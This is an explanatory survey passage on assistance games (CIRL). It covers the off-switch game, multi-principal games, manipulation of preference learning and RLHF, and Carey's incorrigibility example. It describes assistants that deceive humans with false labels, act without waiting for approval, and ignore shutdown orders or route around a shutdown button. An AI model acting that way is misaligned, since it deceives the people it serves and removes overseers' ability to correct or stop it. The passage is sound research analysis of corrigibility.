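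Sometimes both of the computers on offer are CPU machines. A human who picks the one they like better reveals their favourite brand but not whether they prefer GPUs. If all preferences are equally likely, the players earn 1 now and 5 later on average. The assistant can instead make one of the computers look like a GPU machine. The human's choice then reveals the more important preference, and the players earn 0.5 now and 10 later.

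This is closer to ordinary deception than filtering a list is, because the human sees a false label. But the assistant does not need the human to believe every label. A human who knows what the assistant does still has reason to choose by the labels, because some are accurate.

The human could make the false label unnecessary by using a code, such as choosing the first computer if they prefer GPUs and the second if they prefer CPUs. The code would earn the same reward, but the players would have to agree on it beforehand, and the human would have to ignore their immediate preference. Emmons and colleagues prove that in some games, in every optimal pair of policies, either the human gives up immediate reward or the assistant interferes. Messages from the assistant do not help, because the human holds the missing information. With free messages in both directions, there is always an optimal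 pair in which the human chooses naively and the assistant does not interfere.

### Easing the choice of an error-prone human

The assistant can have a reason to interfere even if neither player has private information. Suppose a human has to run a command with one of two options. One option is worth nothing and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with all four possibilities equally likely. The assistant can show the human the full manual, which gives the exact values, or a summary that says only which option is better. If the human sees only the summary, the expected value of the better option is 4.

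A perfectly rational human always chooses the better option and earns 4 on average either way. For a Boltzmann-rational human with β = 1, the expected rewards are

manual: ½ · 7 · e⁷/(e⁷ + 1) + ½ · 1 · e/(e + 1) ≈ 3.86

summary: 4 · e⁴/(e⁴ + 1) ≈ 3.93.

With the manual, the human almost never makes a mistake when the better option is worth 7, but picks the wrong one 27 per cent of the time when it is worth 1. With the summary, the human is wrong 2 per cent of the time in both cases. The summary therefore leads to a higher payoff, but this depends on β.

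| β | Manual | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.60 | 2.39 |
| 0.5 | 3.71 | 3.52 |
| 1 | 3.86 | 3.93 |
| 3 | 3.98 | 4.00 |

In this example, the summary helps fairly careful people (those with β above about 0.77) and harms very careless ones. Emmons and colleagues prove more generally that additional information does not reduce the expected reward from a single decision when β is close enough to zero. When β is large enough, additional information does reduce the expected reward if it affects only how much better the best option is.

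The incentive disappears if the human is rational. Letting the players send messages would not remove it, since neither has private information to report. The result also depends heavily on the Boltzmann formula. The manual makes it clear which option is better, but the simulated human still often chooses the other one because little is at stake. People may well find a short summary easier to use, but the calculation does not take the manual's length into account.

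### An experiment with hidden products

Emmons and colleagues simulated a game in which hiding an option conveys one player's information but destroys the other's. A human chooses one of five products. Each product has two qualities, both random numbers between 0 and 1, and is worth their sum. The human sees only the first quality, while the assistant sees the second quality of some products. The assistant hides between zero and four products, starting with those it expects to be worst. The human then makes a Boltzmann-rational choice among the rest, based on the first quality. The researchers ran 30,000 trials to estimate the average reward in each setting.

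The researchers first let the assistant see the second quality of two products and varied β, the human's rationality, from 0.01 to 100. When the human chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four of the five products, which amounts to making the choice for the human. As the human became more rational, hiding too many products began to lower the reward. The researchers then varied how many products the assistant could assess, from none to all five. With none, each additional hidden product lowered the reward. The more products the assistant could assess, the more it gained from hiding some.

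The rules of the game determine the exact averages for a human who chooses at random and for one who always picks the visible product with the highest first quality.

| Products hidden | Random human, assistant assesses 2 | Accurate human, assistant assesses 0 | Accurate human, assistant assesses 2 | Accurate human, assistant assesses 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.30 | 1.35 | 1.38 |
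| 2 | 1.08 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 1.17 | 1.29 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 1.21 | 1.00 | 1.21 | 1.33 |

When the human is accurate and two products have been assessed, the assistant should hide one of them, but this raises the average reward by only 0.02. Hiding products is the assistant's only way to communicate in this game, so the gains from hiding would shrink or vanish if the assistant could describe what it saw.

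### The off-switch game

Partial observation also affects whether an assistant should let a human switch it off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) studied an assistant that can take a proposed action right away, switch itself off, or wait for the human to either allow the action or switch the assistant off. They proved that if the human is rational and knows what the action is worth, waiting is never worse than the other two options, and is strictly better when the assistant thinks the action could be either good or bad.

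In the partially observable off-switch game of Garber and colleagues, each player has a private observation, so a rational human may no longer know what the assistant's action is worth. In their main example, the assistant has code that would delete some files. Only the human knows which operating system version is running, and only the assistant knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code gives a payoff of 0.

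| Human's system | Running old code | Running new code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human should allow the code only on version 2.0, and the players earn 1 on average. The average rises to 1.75 if the human keeps the same policy but the assistant runs old code without asking and waits only when the code is new. This is the only optimal pair of policies, so the best assistant sometimes acts without asking even when the human is perfectly rational.

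The original result still holds if the assistant's observation adds nothing to what the human's observation reveals about the state. In that case, some optimal policy pair has the assistant always wait, even if neither player knows the full state. If instead the human's observation adds nothing to the assistant's, some optimal policy pair has the assistant never wait.

Giving the human more information never lowers the best achievable payoff, but it can make the assistant wait less. In a variant with three system versions, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, a human who sees only the first digit does best with an assistant that always waits, and the players earn a payoff of 1. If the human sees the full version number, the optimal assistant runs one type of code without asking, and the players earn 4/3. Giving the assistant less information can also make it wait less.

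Communication has similar effects. Allowing more messages never lowers the best payoff, and if the assistant can report everything it sees, there is an optimal pair of policies in which it always waits. But a limited channel can make it wait less often than no channel would. Garber and colleagues describe an assistant with three possible observations, two of them rare. Without messages, it should always wait. With two messages, it can tell the human which rare observation it has made and wait for a decision, but act alone after the common one, so it waits only as often as the rare observations occur. With the published payoffs, always waiting does equally well, but slightly increasing one payoff breaks the tie. With three messages, the assistant can report every observation and again always wait.

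An assistant that bypasses the human in these games does so because this maximises the shared payoff. Garber and colleagues point out that the payoff function may omit some of what people want, in which case the optimal policy may not be desirable.

In the file example, a human who knows the assistant's policy can tell from its waiting that the code is new. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, examines what happens when the human does not draw this kind of inference from a request for oversight. A warehouse robot proposes to grab an item quickly from a high shelf. This is worth 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is about to collapse, and only the robot can tell which. The operator thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of a collapse, so she expects the plan to be worth 0.7 · 430 − 0.3 · 840 = 49 and would approve it if the robot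 asked. Asking carries a penalty of 100, so a robot that foresees her approval goes ahead without asking, even when it knows that the shelf will collapse.

If both players understand that the robot asks only when it has seen a danger, the operator will stop the robot when it asks. The robot is unsure what the operator wants and thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the operator has these preferences. The agreement is then worth at least 0.3 · (0.5 · 840 − 100) = 96 more on average than never asking. In repeated play, the operator can also learn about the danger from the results of earlier actions or from the robot's earlier requests, although a request affects the operator's willingness to intervene only from the next round.

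## What changes when there are several people with different goals?

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggested extending CIRL to several humans, which they describe as "akin to mechanism design", the branch of economics that looks for rules under which self-interested players produce a good outcome. Fickinger and colleagues pursued the idea in 2020 with the multi-principal assistance game (MPAG).

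### The definition

A multi-principal assistance game (MPAG) has N humans and one assistant. Human i has a private reward function Rᵢ, which the assistant does not know at the start. A social welfare function W combines these into one objective, W(R₁, …, R_N), which the assistant tries to maximise. Two common choices for W are the sum of the rewards and the smallest of them. If one option gives two people 9 and 1 and another gives them 4 each, the first has the larger sum (10 against 8), but the second has the larger minimum (4 against 1).

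The assistant's payoff is now W, while each human still wants their own Rᵢ. A human in an MPAG may therefore gain at the others' expense by misleading the assistant, whereas in CIRL the human would lose reward along with it. This can happen with only two people, as in Hadfield-Menell's example of a system's designer and its user, who may conceal preferences that could be used against them later.

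Most results concern a version in which the humans first demonstrate what they want and the assistant then acts alone. Human i's payoff is

w · Rᵢ(own demonstration) + Rᵢ(assistant's actions),

where w is the weight of the demonstration's direct consequences relative to what the assistant does later.

### Gibbard's theorem

A mechanism is a rule, such as a voting system, that turns people's actions into an outcome. A dominant strategy is one that serves a person best whatever the others do. If everyone has one, nobody needs to guess how the others will behave. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite showed in the 1970s that this is rarely possible. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) summarises their result as showing that, with at least three alternatives, people can manipulate broad classes of rules unless a single voter determines the outcome.

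Demonstrations work like votes when w is small, because they matter mainly through their effect on the assistant. Fickinger and colleagues use Gibbard's theorem to show that for small enough w, only two kinds of deterministic mechanism give every human a dominant strategy. In one, a single human chooses among the possible outcomes. In the other, only two outcomes are possible. Randomness helps little, since it only lets the assistant mix two-outcome mechanisms with ones in which a single human chooses among a set of lotteries. For example, the assistant could draw one person at random and do what that person wants. No one would gain by misrepresenting their preferences, but the assistant would ignore what everyone else wants.

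### Misleading an assistant

Gibbard's theorem does not establish how hard manipulation is, so a rule might be safe in practice if nobody could work out how to manipulate it. Fickinger and colleagues tested this on an assistant that pools everyone's demonstrations and runs a standard form of IRL on them. The assistant looks for a reward function whose optimal behaviour matches the average features of the pooled demonstrations. If one human wants it to visit a certain kind of place 20 times and their partner demonstrates 10 visits, the first human should therefore demonstrate 30 to bring the average to 20.

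In the experiment, two simulated humans each gave one demonstration on a 5-by-6 grid with three features. The second human valued the features at 0.9, 1 and 0. When the first human cared only about the first feature, the second did best by demonstrating honestly. When the first human cared only about the third feature, which was worthless to the second, the best response the researchers found was a misleading path. The second human's best demonstration depended on what the first human valued, so this mechanism gives the second human no dominant strategy.

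In a second 2020 paper, the team proved that a human can calculate the best misleading demonstration in polynomial time, so the calculation isn't hard enough to prevent this kind of manipulation. The team compared such exaggeration to what happened with Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016. Pranksters took less than a day to teach it to make racist comments, partly by feeding it extreme examples.

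### Making dishonesty expensive

Demonstrations often have consequences of their own. Fickinger and colleagues call a game "collegial" if the humans earn a large enough share of the reward through their own actions. They prove that every mechanism gives everyone a dominant strategy if

w > M/g,

where M is the largest possible reward and g is the smallest gap, for any human, between the best reward and the next best. If all rewards are whole numbers, the gap is at least 1, so w > M is enough. The reasoning is simplest when each player acts once. Choosing anything but one's favourite then costs at least w · g, and influencing the assistant can gain at most M.

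In a hypothetical example, three people each pull one of three arms, A, B or C. The assistant then pulls the most popular arm K times, choosing A if there is a tie. The first person pulls A and the second pulls B. The third values A at 0, B at 0.1 and C at 0.9.

- If the third person honestly pulls C, they earn 0.9. The result is a three-way tie, so the assistant pulls A, which is worth nothing to them.
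- If they pull B, they earn 0.1 immediately and another 0.1 each time the assistant pulls B, or 0.1(1 + K) in total.

Lying benefits the liar only if K is greater than 8. It does not necessarily hurt the group. If the first person values only A, at 1, and the second values only B, also at 1, each of the assistant's pulls is worth 1.1 in total with the lie and 1.0 without it.

The theorem's condition is much stricter. K pulls by the assistant correspond to w = 1/K, and M/g = 0.9/0.8 for the third person, so the theorem guarantees honesty only for K below 0.89. The condition is this strict because the theorem has to cover every rule the assistant might follow, including strange ones. For example, if the assistant pulled C whenever two people had pulled B, lying would earn the third person 0.1 + 0.9 = 1 even with K = 1.

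Under ordinary plurality voting, even modest direct consequences for votes reduce the incentive to lie. Suppose three voters choose among three options, a random draw breaks ties, and each voter's values for the options add up to 1. A voter whose favourite has no other support can vote for it honestly, causing a three-way tie worth ⅓ on average, or lie by voting for their second choice and make it win. If votes have no direct consequences, lying is better for the voter whenever the second choice is worth more than ⅓, which is true for a third of all possible preferences. If a vote counts as much as the outcome (w = 1), lying is better only when twice the value of the second choice exceeds the value of the favourite plus ⅓, which is true for a ninth of preferences.

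In the grid experiment, the second human became honest once the weight on the demonstration exceeded 100, and social welfare rose significantly. This threshold is not directly comparable with M/g, because the calculation measured the assistant's behaviour by its squared distance from a target. Fickinger and colleagues also argue that Tay would have stayed out of trouble if it had learned from people's work accounts, where offensive posts have consequences for whoever writes them.

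People who rate chatbot answers are in the opposite position, since their ratings usually affect them only through the model trained on those ratings. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study k raters who each want the final model to suit their own preferences. They prove that a single strategic rater can make the result of an existing method almost arbitrarily bad by claiming a strong preference about a feature that nobody actually cares about. They also prove that if a method makes honesty a dominant strategy, it achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the best possible average reward. The proof uses Gibbard's theorem, which implies that such a method either lets one rater dictate the outcome, who may want the opposite of what everyone else wants, or allows at most two outcomes, which may both be bad.

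One way to reduce the incentive to exaggerate is to estimate each rater's reward parameters and take the median for each feature. A rater can move an average as far as they like by exaggerating, but a rater who is already above the median cannot raise it by going further. Raters therefore have little to gain by lying, and the remaining incentive shrinks as each rater labels more examples. The proof relies on the strong assumption that the system can adjust each feature independently of the others.

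### What honest choices leave out

Even honest demonstrations may not reveal what is best for the group. Fickinger and colleagues give an example with two people and three options.

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Second person | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Sum | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |

Option 2 is best by either welfare function, but neither person would choose it for themselves. An assistant that watches both and then commits to one of the options they demonstrated loses 0.2 every round. In the single-human bandit, by contrast, an assistant can find the best arm by copying a human who knows the rewards. Fickinger and colleagues prove that with several humans, regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds even if nobody makes mistakes.

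One proposal is for the assistant to let people choose repeatedly but carry out each person's choice only if it is new. People then reveal a ranking instead of just a favourite. With m options, the ratio of the best possible total reward to the total this method achieves grows no faster than √(m log m), so the guarantee weakens as the number of options increases.

### Whose reward counts for how much?

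The definition of an MPAG leaves the choice of W open. It also assumes that one person's reward is comparable with another's, which behaviour alone cannot establish. Multiplying all of someone's rewards by ten leaves their best choices unchanged but gives them ten times the influence on a sum of rewards. Their mistakes don't reveal the scale of their rewards either, because only the product of rationality and reward affects behaviour in the Boltzmann formula. A person who cares twice as much therefore looks the same as one who is twice as careful. The unknown scale is harmless with a single human, because rescaling the reward does not change which policy is best. Fickinger and colleagues avoid the problem in their bandit model by assuming that everyone's rewards add up to 1, which is both a moral and a technical choice.

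In *How to make AI that works, for us* (BBC Science Focus), CIRL paper co-author Stuart Russell compares the machine's problem to the question of how a moral person or government should act. Russell's slides, published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), mention Robert Nozick's "utility monster", someone who gains so much more from resources than other people do that maximising total utility would give them everything.

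A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy is better for one person without being worse for another. Economists often use a theorem by John Harsanyi, which shows that if people share the same beliefs, any such policy maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities. The theorem does not determine the weights. Critch and Russell (2017) prove in *Servant of Many Masters* that when people's beliefs differ, a Pareto-optimal policy need not maximise a sum with fixed weights.

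In an example from Critch and Russell, a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake is red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it is green. If the robot gives a red cake to Alice and a green one to Bob, each expects 0.9 · 30 = 27, compared with 20 from an equal split. Now suppose the robot maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities, with a fixed weight r for Alice and 1 − r for Bob. Giving Alice the cake scores 30r, splitting it scores 20, and giving it to Bob scores 30(1 − r). The robot would give Alice the red cake only if r were at least ⅔, and Bob the green one only if r were at most ⅓, so no fixed weight allows both. Critch and Russell show that the weights should instead shift towards whoever predicted the robot's observations better.

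This amounts to settling a bet. Alice and Bob both prefer it beforehand, but only because at least one of them is badly wrong. Whatever the colour, the bet produces a total utility of 30, while splitting the cake would produce 40.

### People outside the welfare function

An assistant can also affect people whom it does not serve. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) simulates an assistant that moves boxes around a grid to help one user while a bystander pursues other goals. The assistant was trained to increase the user's "empowerment", meaning how strongly a person's actions influence what happens next. The bystander lost empowerment, compared with a reference assistant, in 27 to 96 per cent of the generated environments, depending on the conditions. The training objective neither rewarded nor penalized harm to the bystander. A scheduling assistant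 could cause similar harm by repeatedly booking the last free meeting room for its manager. Neither simulated person adapted to the assistant, so the experiment does not show whether people would find ways around it.

Assistants based on language models increasingly deal directly with several users. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) gives each user a separate utility function and calls the move from one principal to several a "qualitative shift" that requires new training objectives and tests. In the same year, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved learning guarantees, but only for one human and one assistant with a shared reward.

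### An assistant with the wrong reward function

An assistant and a single human can also end up pursuing different payoffs if the assistant has a wrong model of the reward. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) illustrates this with a programming error. The human's θ is either 0 or 1, with equal probability. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ = 0 and −50 if θ = 1. A safe action is worth 1. In 10 per cent of cases, the assistant's program has a sign error and computes the value of the risky action as 2 + 52θ.

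The faulty assistant is still uncertain about θ, but it expects the risky action to earn either 2 or 54, so nothing it could learn about θ would change its choice. It values shutting down at 0, so it takes the action and ignores any order to shut down. In the 5 per cent of cases where the sign is wrong and θ = 1, the action loses 50. Even with the best possible outcomes in the other cases, the average is 0.5 · 2 + 0.45 · 1 − 0.05 · 50 = −1.05.

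This is consistent with the proof in the off-switch game that waiting for a rational, informed human is never worse, because that proof assumes the assistant has correct beliefs about the reward. Carey objects that a shutdown button is meant for situations where other safeguards have failed, which may include programming errors.

Carey then considers some repairs:

- **Forced shutdown.** If the program always obeys a shutdown order, the human can ask for the safe action and shut down a faulty assistant. The average rises to 0.9. But if the faulty assistant can take a route on which the button does not work, it will, and the expected loss returns.
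- **A large reward for shutting down.** The assistant then shuts down even when it is working properly, and the human gains nothing.
- **Compensation.** The assistant receives as much for shutting down as it expected to earn by continuing. This works if avoiding the button has a small cost, but fails if avoiding it brings a small benefit.

Adam Gleave, who wrote the post *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* with Rachel Freedman, replies in a comment on it that any method can fail if people implement it wrongly. He adds that, as far as he knows, the researchers who proposed CIRL never believed that it ensured obedience under Carey's assumptions. The post finds that an assistant may also disobey without any programming error, for instance if the game lasts many rounds and being switched off would end its chance to propose something better. But in most of these cases the assistant pauses or waits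 for more information and is unlikely to carry out the action that the human rejected, whereas Carey's faulty assistant goes ahead with it.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a related dispute. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that an assistant with a faulty way of learning preferences could finish gathering information, settle on the wrong reward and then have no reason to let people switch it off. Russell replied that the assistant would start from a weak prior, which rules out very little, and converge gradually, so it would still allow the shutdown.

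Whether an assistant obeys depends largely on whether its prior includes the truth. Suppose Carey's faulty assistant gave a 10 per cent probability to the correct sign, and that people order a shutdown by mistake 1 per cent of the time. The assistant would start with a 5 per cent probability that the risky action loses 50. An order to shut down would raise this to about 84 per cent, and the assistant would obey. If it gives the correct sign no probability, no number of orders will correct it. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) similarly reports that an assistant whose model lacks some features of the reward obeys less than it should, while irrelevant extra features make it obey more. The paper therefore recommends a more complex model.

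Carey doubts that designers can make a model broad enough, because exact reasoning about every possible world and reward is intractable and the necessary shortcuts may contain errors. Testing the model against the human's behaviour does not catch every error. If an assistant cannot tell a good action from a bad one, it may predict the human's choices perfectly and still carry out the bad action every time. Carey therefore recommends building a system with a small shutdown module that programmers can verify separately and that the system has no incentive to remove or bypass, even if the rest of its program is wrong. Carey thinks a CIRL framework could describe such a system, but does not construct one.
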